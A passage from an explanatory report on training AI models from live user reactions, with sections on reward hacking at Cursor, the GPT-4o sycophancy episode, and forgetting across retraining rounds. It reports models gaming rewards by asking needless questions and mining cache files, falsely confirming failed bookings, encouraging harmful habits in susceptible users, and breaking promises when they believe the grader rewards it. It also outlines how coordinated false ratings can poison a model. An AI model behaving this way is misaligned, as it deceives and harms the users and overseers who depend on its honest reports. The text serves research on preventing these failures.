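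| Probability of a broken call | Start | 1 update | 2 updates | 3 updates | 4 updates | 5 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken calls discarded | 5% | 7% | 9% | 14% | 26% | 52% |
| Broken calls counted as failures | 52% | 29% | 15% | 10% | 7% | 5% |

The behavior grows slowly at first, because training has few examples of it to reinforce, and then faster. An engineer who checked after two updates might not notice the problem. The effect reverses on easy tasks. If working attempts succeed 80% of the time, they earn +0.6 on average, and discarding broken calls makes those calls rarer. The fault therefore appears mainly on hard tasks, where people are least surprised to see an agent fail.

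Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples, as the second row shows. More generally, filtering a type of output out of training data can encourage it, because the removed output becomes the best option on tasks where everything else scores below zero.

### Needless clarifying questions

The second reward hack was harder to fix. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and users could reject risky ones. Composer learned to avoid these rejections by asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Jackson and colleagues report that nothing in the reward ever discouraged this, so without intervention the rate of editing fell steeply.

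The arithmetic is the same as for broken calls, but Cursor couldn't count every question as a failure. If a user writes "fix the login page" and the project has two login pages, the model should ask which one. Cursor saw in its monitoring that the edit rate was falling and changed the reward to stabilise it, but it hasn't published the new formula.

Tab's reward is also zero for doing nothing, which works as intended because a programmer who gets no suggestion just keeps typing. But when an agent asks an unnecessary question in the middle of a job, the user has to answer it and wait again, and a reward of zero doesn't penalize the agent for that extra work and delay.

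Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes hacks more likely but also harder to get away with. The model can exploit any weakness in how Cursor collects the data, converts them into signals or calculates the reward. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, but real users want their work done and will react badly, which shows Cursor what to fix. This works only for hacks that annoy users, who may never notice a hidden defect and may enjoy flattery. Cursor says it caught the second of the two hacks in the post through monitoring, not complaints.

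Models can also hack simulated tasks. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 partly on tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature that an agent had deleted from a codebase. In one case, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the model worked out a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct an interface. Cursor found these cases using agents that monitored the training.

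### Simulated environments and real users

Most of Composer's training takes place in simulation. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, describes how the team makes the simulation realistic. Each attempt at a task runs in its own virtual machine (a software imitation of a full computer), with a browser if needed. The agent has the same tools as in the real product, and a private copy of Cursor's servers answers its requests. A single cluster can run hundreds of thousands of these machines.

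All this reproduces only the computer, and Jackson and colleagues say the user is much harder to simulate because a model that plays a user introduces errors of its own. Li and colleagues' results support this, since their simulated users gave usable feedback far more often than real ones did. Real requests are also vaguer than test questions. Half the task descriptions in CursorBench have 390 characters or fewer, while the typical length in the public benchmarks Cursor compared it with is 1,185 to 3,055 characters.

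Cassano adds that the model can sometimes tell when an environment is simulated, and then tries tricks that earned rewards in earlier simulations. Training on real sessions avoids this problem but has serious drawbacks.

| | Simulated training | Live training |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts at each task | Often 16 or more | One |
| Person giving the task | None, or a model playing the user | A real user |
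| Result of a bad attempt | Wasted computing time | A user gets bad work |
| Can the company reset and repeat it? | Yes | No |
| Use of hardware | Generation and training overlap | Training waits for new data |

The last row shows a trade-off between efficiency and fresh data. In simulation, some processors generate attempts while others train, so neither group waits for the other. The attempts come from slightly outdated weights, though Cursor reduces the lag by loading new weights even in the middle of an attempt. Dzhulgakov estimates that running both groups at once lowers the quality of the updates by a few percent but avoids leaving half the hardware idle. Live training at Cursor uses only data from the current version, and Cassano calls it "pretty inefficient" because the processors spend a long time waiting.

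Live training also can't create a useful model from nothing. People won't use a bad agent, and without users there is no feedback. Cursor therefore teaches Composer reasoning and tool use in simulation, and starts live training only when it considers the model good enough to release. Dzhulgakov calls the live stage "the cherry on top". The published numbers fit that description, though they measure different things. A new base model, further training on code and simulated RL raised the CursorBench score from 44.2 for Composer 1.5 to 61.3 for Composer 2. Live training of Composer 1.5 improved the A/B measures by 2% to 10%.

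### Tasks that last for hours

When Jackson and colleagues wrote, most of Composer's interactions were short, and users reacted within an hour of an edit. Feedback on longer tasks can arrive after Cursor has replaced the model that did the work. If a programmer gives an agent a job at six in the evening and reads the result at nine the next morning, three newer versions may have gone live by then, with a release every five hours.

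When feedback on a long task arrives late, Cursor could wait for it, but that would slow every update. It could use the old trajectory with an importance ratio, but an overnight job may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, which would make the ratio extremely unreliable. Or it could train only on feedback that arrives in time, but then the model would learn from short tasks and get no correction on long ones. Cassano expects to have to lengthen the cycle as tasks get longer, even though his team had been trying to shorten it.

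The model also gets less feedback. A programmer who used to send 40 small requests a day might hand over two large jobs instead. Jackson and colleagues expect each reaction to be more informative, because the user judges a finished result rather than a single edit. But one verdict on a long job doesn't show which of several hundred steps was responsible for it, which is known as the credit assignment problem.

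Cursor has worked on this problem in simulation, training Composer 2.5 with hints similar to those in *OpenClaw-RL*. If the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist and then recovers, the mistake hardly affects the final reward, so Cursor inserts a reminder of the available tools just before the faulty step. It then trains the model, at that step only, to act without the reminder as it would with it. The method could in principle work on live sessions if something reliably identifies the faulty step.

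### Where companies use live training

Cursor was still using live RL a few weeks after it launched Composer 2 in March 2026. Cassano said on the Sequoia Capital podcast that Cursor's training included real user data and that it was releasing a new version every few hours.

It is less clear whether Cursor trained later models on live use. The announcement of Composer 2.5 in May describes RL in simulated environments and doesn't mention live training. The same is true of Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) and Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7*, which announced the larger models that Cursor then built with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI unit. These omissions don't prove that Cursor stopped, because the main text of the Composer 2 report doesn't mention live training either, and Cassano confirmed it soon afterwards. But the RL for Grok 4.7 concentrated on problems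 that take many hours, and a five-hour cycle is poorly suited to those.

Records of use also reach these models by a slower route. Grok 4.5's training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor, some of which showed how programmers work with agents. The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor* reports that SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in 2026. At the end of November, the product became Grok Build, keeping the scaffold that had made it popular (Bonifacic, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026).

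The ride-hailing company Lyft successfully used live RL to improve a production service in 2021, with a system that assigns drivers to passengers. Behdin and colleagues describe how the system updated its estimates from the outcome of each match, so it could react to concerts, bad weather and the effects of its own decisions, since every assignment moves a driver to another part of the city. Lyft credited the system with more than $30 million in extra revenue a year. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), from an open-source RL project, called Tab the first successful use of live RL to improve a production service, which may be true of language models.

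Behdin and colleagues conclude from such cases that a deployed system should keep learning whenever it still receives a reward and its environment is too complex to master in advance. The argument is convincing for Lyft, where a completed ride is close to what both the company and its customers want. Composer's reward matched good work less closely, and engineers had to fix it twice. Even so, Lyft's engineers wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult" and ran extensive experiments before using the algorithm worldwide.

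## What models learn when user reactions are the reward

A reward taken from user reactions measures how much someone approves of an answer when they react. Approval is a fair guide to quality when the user can check the answer, as a programmer can by running the code. It is a worse guide when the user can't see the mistake or when the harm comes months later. Users may also approve of answers that go against other people's interests. For example, a landlord may approve of a letter that persuades a tenant to give up a deposit the landlord should return.

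### How approval can favour the worse answer

Suppose someone asks an assistant to review a bakery plan that prices each loaf below what it costs to make. Answer A praises the plan, while answer B points out the mistake. Suppose 80% of users would approve of A and 55% would approve of B. If approval earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, A averages 0.80 and B averages 0.55. Training therefore makes praise more likely, even though a baker who follows the plan will lose money on every loaf. More ratings wouldn't help, because they would only make the estimates of the two averages more precise.

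Companies usually combine approval with other rewards, for example:

total reward = w × approval + (1 − w) × judge's score

Here w is the weight on user approval, between 0 and 1. Suppose a judge model gives the honest answer, B, a slightly higher score than A, 0.6 against 0.5. With w at 0.2, B leads by 0.59 to 0.56. With w at 0.4, A leads by 0.62 to 0.58. The lead changes when w is about 0.29. The users' and judge's scores stay the same throughout, so a modest change in the weighting is enough to make training favour flattery.

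### GPT-4o in April 2025

Something like this happened to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

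OpenAI gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It calls this an early assessment and reports no training run that left out only the ratings, so we can't tell how much of the flattery the ratings caused.

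OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test liked it. But OpenAI's A/B tests track thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so the trial measured much the same thing the update had trained the model to increase. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The experts who tested the model by hand didn't report sycophancy. Some were more worried about a change in tone and style, and some felt its behavior was "slightly off". OpenAI chose the users' approval over those impressions and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

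By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed its release process. It committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also began adding sycophancy tests, promised to give hands-on testing more weight, and planned an optional early trial for users who want to give feedback.

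In its first account, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight in training. That should help when a user regrets following some advice a month later, but not in a case like the baker's, where the user never finds out why the business failed. OpenAI also promised more personalisation, which lets people choose a less flattering assistant. But the more a model knows about a user, the better it can learn what that user likes to hear. OpenAI has seen ChatGPT's memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect.

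### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues had studied this danger the year before in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model that had already had safety training, on ratings from users played by language models. The conversations started from about 128,000 different situations. The training method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, resembles DPO but works with single answers marked good or bad, the form thumbs ratings come in. After each round, the updated model talked to the users again and collected new ratings.

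| Setting | What the simulated user approved of | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking a ticket | Hearing no bad news about the booking | To say a failed booking had worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky step | Having enjoyed it in the short term | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

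These behaviors appeared within a few rounds. Models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion weights, learned them too.

In these runs, every simulated user rewarded bad answers, which is unrealistic for therapy, where many people value hard truths. So the researchers reran the therapy setting with a mixed population, in which only users described as gullible or dependent on the chatbot approved of harmful encouragement. Even when these users made up 2% of the population, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else proper advice.

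In a simplified case where the 2% approve only of encouragement and the others only of good advice, a model that gives everyone good advice pleases 98 users in 100. A model that can tell the two groups apart can please all 100, so training keeps pushing it to look for differences between users. The model still told them apart when the gullible users were no longer described as gullible. Paid annotators are a safer source of ratings in this respect, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer and can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general.

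Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal the problem. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same on them as before training. Some of the reassuring results on learning from users' messages have the same weakness. Kleine Buening and colleagues found that training on raw complaints did little damage, but they used general benchmarks, which can miss bad behavior aimed at a few people. A random sample of 1,000 therapy conversations would include about 20 with susceptible users. A reader would probably notice the harmful advice, but could dismiss it as a 2% error rate unless they compared susceptible users with the rest.

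Reading the model's reasoning might not help either. When Williams and colleagues let a trained model reason privately before it answered, the reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

### Why filtering the training data didn't solve it

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they mixed examples of safe behavior into every round. In the therapy setting, this had little effect on the model's behavior, even when such examples made up 75% of the training data. But it did improve the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer while giving much the same harmful advice.

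The second remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and remove the harmful ones before training. The team tried giving it a general instruction, a written list of principles, and a five-point scale of harm, and also tried using the harmful conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had worked, but the model learned to discourage users from travelling instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. GPT-4o-mini was worse at recognising this as manipulation, and users would also find it harder to detect than a missing ticket.

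In the therapy and politics settings, the filter caught most of the openly harmful answers, but the model still learned harmful behavior from the borderline answers that the filter let through.

Later research on reward hacking by Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, describes the same weakness. Penalising detected cheating can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses, so a monitor that works well early in training may be useless by the end. Their alternative, GRAFT, still trains on the detected cheating but directs the resulting changes into a separate set of weights, which the developers delete after training. This also removed some kinds of cheating that the monitor couldn't detect, possibly because they were similar enough to the detected kinds to depend on the same weights. So far, the method has worked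 on small models with simple monitors. The experiments dealt with cheating on tasks, so they don't show whether it would work for flattery.

Williams and colleagues did not study real users, and they concede that their setting with risky advice is unrealistic. They cite a study by Wen and others from the same year, in which training on annotators' feedback led models to mislead real people about factual and coding questions. The later case of GPT-4o, which involved ordinary users, supports the finding on sycophancy but not the one on targeting, since OpenAI reported no sign that the model had singled out susceptible people. Williams and colleagues showed that the incentive can produce targeting, but they did not estimate how often this happens in real products.

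### Siding with the grader

A model can learn to flatter people without any concept of a rating. It can also learn a more general strategy: working out what its grader rewards and doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. The grader here is the automated process that scores a model's outputs, not a user.

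Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that wants a high score and a model that wants to do what its developers intend act alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed:

1. They generated thousands of fictional memos, articles and transcripts. In one collection, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other, the preferences are the other way round.
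2. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on each collection. The documents described only what each side wanted, never how AI models behave, so that the model had no behavior to copy.
3. They gave both copies the same task. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then finds that it can't finish the job without it.
4. They compared how often the two copies broke the promise. A large gap means that the model's honesty depends on what it thinks the grader rewards.

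They did this with two checkpoints from the RL training of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Both came from a run aimed at capabilities, without safety training, so neither is the model customers used. The table shows how often each broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

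The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Højmark and colleagues use log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), for much of the study because a rate already close to 0% or 100% has little room to fall or rise further. On that scale, the gap in the table grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise close to 87% of the time before it read any of the documents, so the large change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. A second task, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, produced the same pattern.

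The researchers also studied conflicts over harmless coding preferences, such as single or double quotation marks, between the grader and users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. They tested four checkpoints of o3 on 14 sets of coding tasks, and on average, later checkpoints followed the grader's preference more often. When the documents described a conflict between two of the other authorities, the gap between how often the model followed each one changed little. The shift toward the grader was clear on short Python problems, but results were mixed on a set of more realistic agent tasks.

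To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, then tested whether the documents revealed whom each version was trained to please. They mostly did, although the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned that way, with an average shift towards the grader of 33 percentage points. In a version that outside researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests, the average shift was 86 points. The same kind of training raised the shift from 2 points to 15 in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model.

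It isn't clear how general the effect is. A participant in a training course repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect (vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL on tasks that a program can check. It may not be a reward-seeker, or it may not have recalled the documents during the task, which Højmark and colleagues found was sometimes a problem in their own tests.

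In the o3 experiment, users also wanted something different from what the grader rewarded. When a company trains on user reactions, the reward comes from the user, so a reward-seeking model would try to do whatever it expected the user to approve of. If a booking failed and the user couldn't see the error message, that could mean telling the user it had succeeded.

### Why reward-seeking might spread

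The equation for Composer's broken tool calls in the previous section applies to any habit that earns more on average than the alternatives. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures in training that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

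If a model makes 1,000 training attempts at one type of task, it gets 1,000 chances to learn what works there. If the attempts are spread evenly over 100 types, it gets only ten chances at each, but it can practise working out what will score well on all 1,000. Variety could therefore make reward-seeking improve faster than the separate skills, provided that reward-seeking raises scores to begin with and carries over from one task to another.

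Requests to a general assistant vary greatly, and the main thing they share is a person who may approve of the answer. The framework therefore gives a reason to watch for general people-pleasing in live training. We would need measurements from such training to know how large the effect is.

### False and coordinated feedback

Everything so far assumes that users rate honestly. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) shows that a dishonest user can change the answers a model gives other users, with only prompts and ratings. The attacker writes a prompt that makes the model produce a desired answer some of the time, then approves of that answer and rejects the others. After the company trains on the ratings, the model also gives the attacker's answer to people who never used the prompt. A few hundred ratings had a measurable effect, even when mixed with honest ones.

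Methods that learn from the user's next message could make the attack easier, because an attacker can write out the false correction. Williams and colleagues also raise the possibility that people could, perhaps without meaning to, use feedback to train a model to behave harmfully only with their own profile.

Honest ratings offer the least protection against manipulation on subjects that few people ask about. Suppose 50 honest users have each rated one answer about a small company, and one attacker adds 500 ratings. The attacker has then supplied 91% of the ratings. If the developer counts at most five ratings per account on any subject, that share falls to 9%, and the attacker needs 100 accounts to get back to 91%. The limit makes an attack harder but won't stop an organised group, which may be made up of real customers who sincerely want the model to praise their side.

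Developers can also make such attacks harder by excluding ratings on conversations where the prompt told the model what to say, though a careful attacker will make the instruction less obvious. They can look for accounts that rate the same narrow subject in the same direction within a few days. A second reward for accuracy helps if the judge knows the subject, which is least likely for obscure facts. Before release, engineers can ask the old and new checkpoints the same factual questions and investigate any answer that has changed without a reason.

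Some attacks will get through, so a developer should record which ratings went into each checkpoint. If it later finds a bad group of accounts, it can go back to a clean checkpoint and retrain without their ratings.

### When real users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues reasonably answer much of this by arguing that annoyed users expose cheating. The Cursor team adds that a higher reward means a better model by definition if the reward captures what users want, but this condition is hard to meet.

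The GPT-4o case partly supports the reply. OpenAI's prepared tests missed the model's sycophancy, and a few days of live use exposed it. But the A/B test before release also used real people, and their approval counted in favour of the release.

Users can correct the reward only if they notice the fault, dislike it and react in time for the reaction to count.

| Fault | Does the user notice? | Does the rating reflect it? |
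|---|---|---|
| A crash the first time the code runs | Yes | Yes |
| A false booking confirmation | Yes, on the day of travel | Only if the company waits |
| Praise for a bad business plan | Perhaps, a year later | Unlikely |
| Encouragement of a harmful habit | Sometimes | It may raise the rating |
| Harm to someone else | Often not | The injured person has no rating button |

Live training on user reactions therefore suits a code editor better than a companion or an adviser. A developer can make it suitable for more products by adding evidence that doesn't depend on the user's approval, such as the airline's record of the booking, or by asking users again after a few weeks. But waiting conflicts with the need for fresh data. If a company on a five-hour cycle asked again after 30 days, it could have released more than 140 newer checkpoints since the one that gave the advice.

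## Forgetting and drift over repeated rounds

Each of those 140 checkpoints would normally start from the weights of the one before it. Training improves the model on the latest data, but a plain SFT or RL loss doesn't protect abilities that those data leave out. When a model loses old abilities during new training, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting. They first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it still affects large language models.

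### How learning one task damages another

Forgetting happens because different tasks share the same weights. For example, a model might have only two weights, a and b, and output a times its first input plus b times its second. In the old task, the inputs are 1 and 1, and the right output is 2. In the new task, the inputs are 1 and 0, and the right output is 3.

| | a | b | Old task (should be 2) | New task (should be 3) |
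|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before new training | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| After training on the new task only | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| After training on both | 3 | −1 | 2 | 3 |

The new task multiplies weight b by zero, so training on it changes only weight a, which makes the model's answer to the old task wrong. Lowering b as well would have let the model do both tasks, but nothing in the new data required it. A language model has billions of weights, and most of them affect many kinds of text.

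Retraining may do the most harm to abilities that are partly related to the new data. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, trained models on one subject at a time and tested them on others. Scores mostly rose on tests that were very similar to the training data or very different from it, and the largest losses were on tests in between. Scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, dropped in all 12 main runs, including those trained on science.

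### From one update to fifty

If each update lowers a model's score on some old skill by 0.2 percentage points, the loss from one update is too small to detect on a test of 1,000 questions, where a score of 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Fifty such updates, which take about ten days on a five-hour cycle, can each pass a comparison with the previous version and together lower the score by 10 points.

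A penalty on each version's KL divergence from its predecessor limits each update but not the total drift. KL divergence measures the difference between two models' output probabilities, and for small changes it grows roughly with the square of the change in the weights. If fifty equal updates all push the weights in the same direction, the KL divergence between the first and last versions is about 2,500 times that of a single update. If the directions are unrelated, it is about 50 times as large.

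Forgetting can slow as training rounds accumulate. *STABLE* (2026) tested an image classifier, using a training method that limits how much the model changes on each task. Average forgetting was 4.15% after 10 tasks, 8.63% after 50 and 9.88% after 100. A ten-task test would therefore have been a poor guide to forgetting after 50 tasks, but the next 50 added only 1.25 percentage points. The model had forgotten the oldest third of the tasks no more than the middle third. A language model trained without such a limit may forget more.

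A stable average score can also hide losses. If a new version fails 50 questions that the old one answered correctly and correctly answers 50 that the old one failed, the score stays the same, but customers who relied on the lost answers will notice. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites research that found large losses of this kind while average scores stayed steady.

A developer can avoid this build-up by starting every round from the same base model, as in the plain periodic method in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*.

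### Replay, penalties and small adapters

Replay, the most common defence, mixes old data into the new training set. In the two-weight example, it corresponds to the last row of the table. The other common defence is a KL penalty:

total loss = SFT loss + β × KL divergence from the original model

In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) tested both defences on LoRA add-ons. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights on five writing tasks, such as simplifying text, using 1,000 examples per task. They replayed ordinary web text because the original training data weren't public. The losses below are in points, averaged over six general benchmarks, and the gains are in points of similarity to a reference answer.

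| Training | Lost on general benchmarks | Gained on the new task |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA alone | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| With replay | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| With a weak KL penalty (β = 0.001) | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| With a stronger KL penalty (β = 0.01) | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| With replay and the weak penalty | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| With replay and the stronger penalty | −0.1 | 1.5 |

The first row shows that using small adapters does not by itself protect a model from forgetting. The adapters had less than 0.5% as many weights as the models, but their effect extends through the large matrices they modify. Larger models also lost more. The 14-billion-weight model fell from 68.3 to about 47.4, below the score of the untrained 1.5-billion-weight model. Replay with the weak penalty kept the full gain on the new task and removed more than four-fifths of the loss.

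Replay can even help with the new task. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (Kotha and Liang, 2026) reports that it raised an 8-billion-weight model's success at navigating websites by 4.5%. Companies that have the original data can use them directly. The recipe in the *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026), for example, combines part of the base model's published training data with new text from the unmodified base model. When the old data are missing, *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) recommends generated text as a substitute, but Riemer and colleagues couldn't get enough variety from it to make much difference.

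Replay gets harder as a loop goes on, because each round adds more old data to retrain on. A company also has to keep that data, which conflicts with deleting users' chats when they ask.

### Updating only a few memory slots

Another remedy is to store new facts in weights that the rest of the model rarely uses. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, replaced one layer of a 1.3-billion-weight model with a table of a million memory slots. For each token, the model looks up a small number of slots. During an update, software counts which slots the new text uses and gives each a score:

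score = share of lookups in the new text × log( (N + 1) / (n + 1) )

N is the number of batches of ordinary text in a comparison set, and n is the number of those batches that use the slot. A slot that nearly every batch uses scores near zero. Training changes only the 500 highest-scoring slots and freezes everything else.

In one experiment, researchers taught a model 1,000 trivia facts one after another, then tested it on unrelated questions. Its score on those questions fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse updates. Sparse updates taught the model the new facts at least as well as the other two methods did.

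*Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller repeat with less favourable results. The team added memory layers to an existing model with half a billion weights and trained it on medical exam questions. Sparse updates gained 2.5 points on the exam questions and lost 0.4 on general trivia. LoRA gained 4.6 and lost about 6, and full fine-tuning gained 5.4 and lost 9.3. A sparse variant that gained 3.4 points lost 3.3, so part of the protection against forgetting came from learning less. Both studies used very small models by current standards.

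### Why on-policy training forgets less

On-policy training, in which the model learns from its own latest outputs, tends to change the model less. Suppose a question has two correct answers. The model gives the first 60% of the time, the second 10% of the time and a wrong answer 30% of the time. RL that rewards any correct answer ideally scales up both in proportion, to 86% and 14%. If the examples for SFT all use the second answer, SFT moves it to 100%. Both models are now always right, but their KL divergences from the original are:

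- RL: log(1/0.7) = 0.36
- SFT: log(1/0.1) = 2.30

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested whether this distance explains forgetting. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry and tool use with both RL and SFT, using dozens of settings for each and no KL penalty in the RL runs. As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on older abilities barely changed with RL but fell with SFT. In mathematics, even small gains from SFT came with sharp drops in those scores.

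The KL divergence on the new task predicted forgetting for both methods. A curve fitted to it explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image classifier. In the classifier, the size of the weight change explained much less, between 34% and 58% depending on the measure. This fits Riemer and colleagues' finding that a small adapter can do a lot of damage.

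The classifier experiment also showed that RL isn't essential for reducing forgetting. The classifier had to label digits as even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image. When the researchers used SFT to train it on the correct labels closest to its existing behavior, it forgot less than it did with RL. They don't know whether staying close to existing behavior also reduces forgetting in the largest models.

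Training only on the model's own correct answers preserved old abilities about as well as full RL. This supports having a model retry after a complaint and training it on the attempts that pass a check. But *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that answers collected once from the starting model weren't enough to prevent forgetting, while generating new ones on each pass through the data greatly reduced it.

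### Conflicting results on self-distillation

Many companies have example answers but no reward to train on. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses on-policy context distillation, giving the teacher each example as a hint. On a tool-use dataset, Qwen 2.5 7B solved 42% of the tasks alone and 100% as the teacher, with the examples in its prompt. The teacher was also about half as far from the original model as a model trained by SFT (0.68 against 1.26).

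The researchers trained the model on tool use, science and medicine in sequence. With SFT, each skill declined once training moved to the next, but with self-distillation the model kept the earlier skills while learning new ones. After self-distillation on facts about natural disasters in 2025, the model answered 89% of the questions fully correctly, compared with 80% after SFT. Self-distillation took about four times as long as SFT and did not fully prevent the loss of older abilities. It also depends on a model that learns well from examples in its prompt. It did worse than SFT on a model with 3 billion weights, but four points better with 7 billion and seven points better with 14 billion.

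Wang and colleagues got the opposite result with a related method, SDPO, in which the teacher sees feedback or a correct solution. They trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. With a frozen teacher, the model scored 56.4% on a mathematics competition after the first stage but 34.4% at the end, close to its initial 32.7%. Its tool-use score fell from 48.9% before training to 9.9% at the end. GRPO, the RL method, learned more slowly but finished above the starting level in every category.

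*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* had found self-distillation the best of its methods at keeping three skills, so the evidence is mixed. Wang and colleagues argue that the teacher still determines what the model learns, even though on-policy data determine where it is corrected. A teacher that can see the solution may assign a higher probability to one wording or line of reasoning, and training then pushes every token towards it even when other answers are equally good. Averaging the weights from before and after training recovered part of the lost performance. In one version, a logic score rose from 74.5% to 79.4%, while the mathematics score fell from 56.4% to 50.2%. The evidence is currently stronger for RL in a loop with many rounds and a reliable reward.

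### Google's sleep framework

Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, propose separate periods for using a model and for storing what it has learned. Their model has blocks of weights that update at different speeds. While the model is in use, the fast blocks take in new information. During "sleep", the system activates unused weights in slower blocks and distils the new knowledge into them, so it doesn't have to overwrite older knowledge. In a second stage, called dreaming, the model writes practice material for itself and gets a reward if training on it improves its performance.

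In one test, models had to learn two languages absent from their original training, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other, and translate both into English. A standard model with the learning material in its context lost most of its gains when it had to learn both languages. The version with three storage stages did nearly as well as when it learned each language separately.

Another test measured how many questions the model could answer about passages it had studied but could no longer see.

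| Method | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL (an earlier self-training method) | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |
| Full sleep method | 48.9% | 46.2% |

Most of the improvement came from dreaming, and SEAL already did something similar. The system learned the 200 passages in a single run, so the test doesn't show what happens after 200 separate updates. Google Research's *The sleep framework* presented the method to a wider audience in October 2026 as a way to keep adding facts with less forgetting. The method builds on the team's earlier Nested Learning design. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer in *Teaching AI to learn* that Nested Learning was "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". The two-language result is better than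 Liu's description would suggest, but two languages are a short sequence.

### Training on the model's own outputs

Dreaming, self-distillation and filtered retries all train a model on text it wrote. Without new information from outside, this narrows what the model produces. If a model gives a correct but unusual answer 1% of the time, a sample of 100 outputs has a 37% chance of not including it. A new model trained only on a sample without that answer may stop producing it, and later rounds then can't restore it.

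Shumailov and colleagues drew wide attention to model collapse in 2024. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes it as a gradual loss of information about the real data as each model trains on the previous one's output. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models collapsed when synthetic data replaced the real data, but not when it accumulated alongside the real data.

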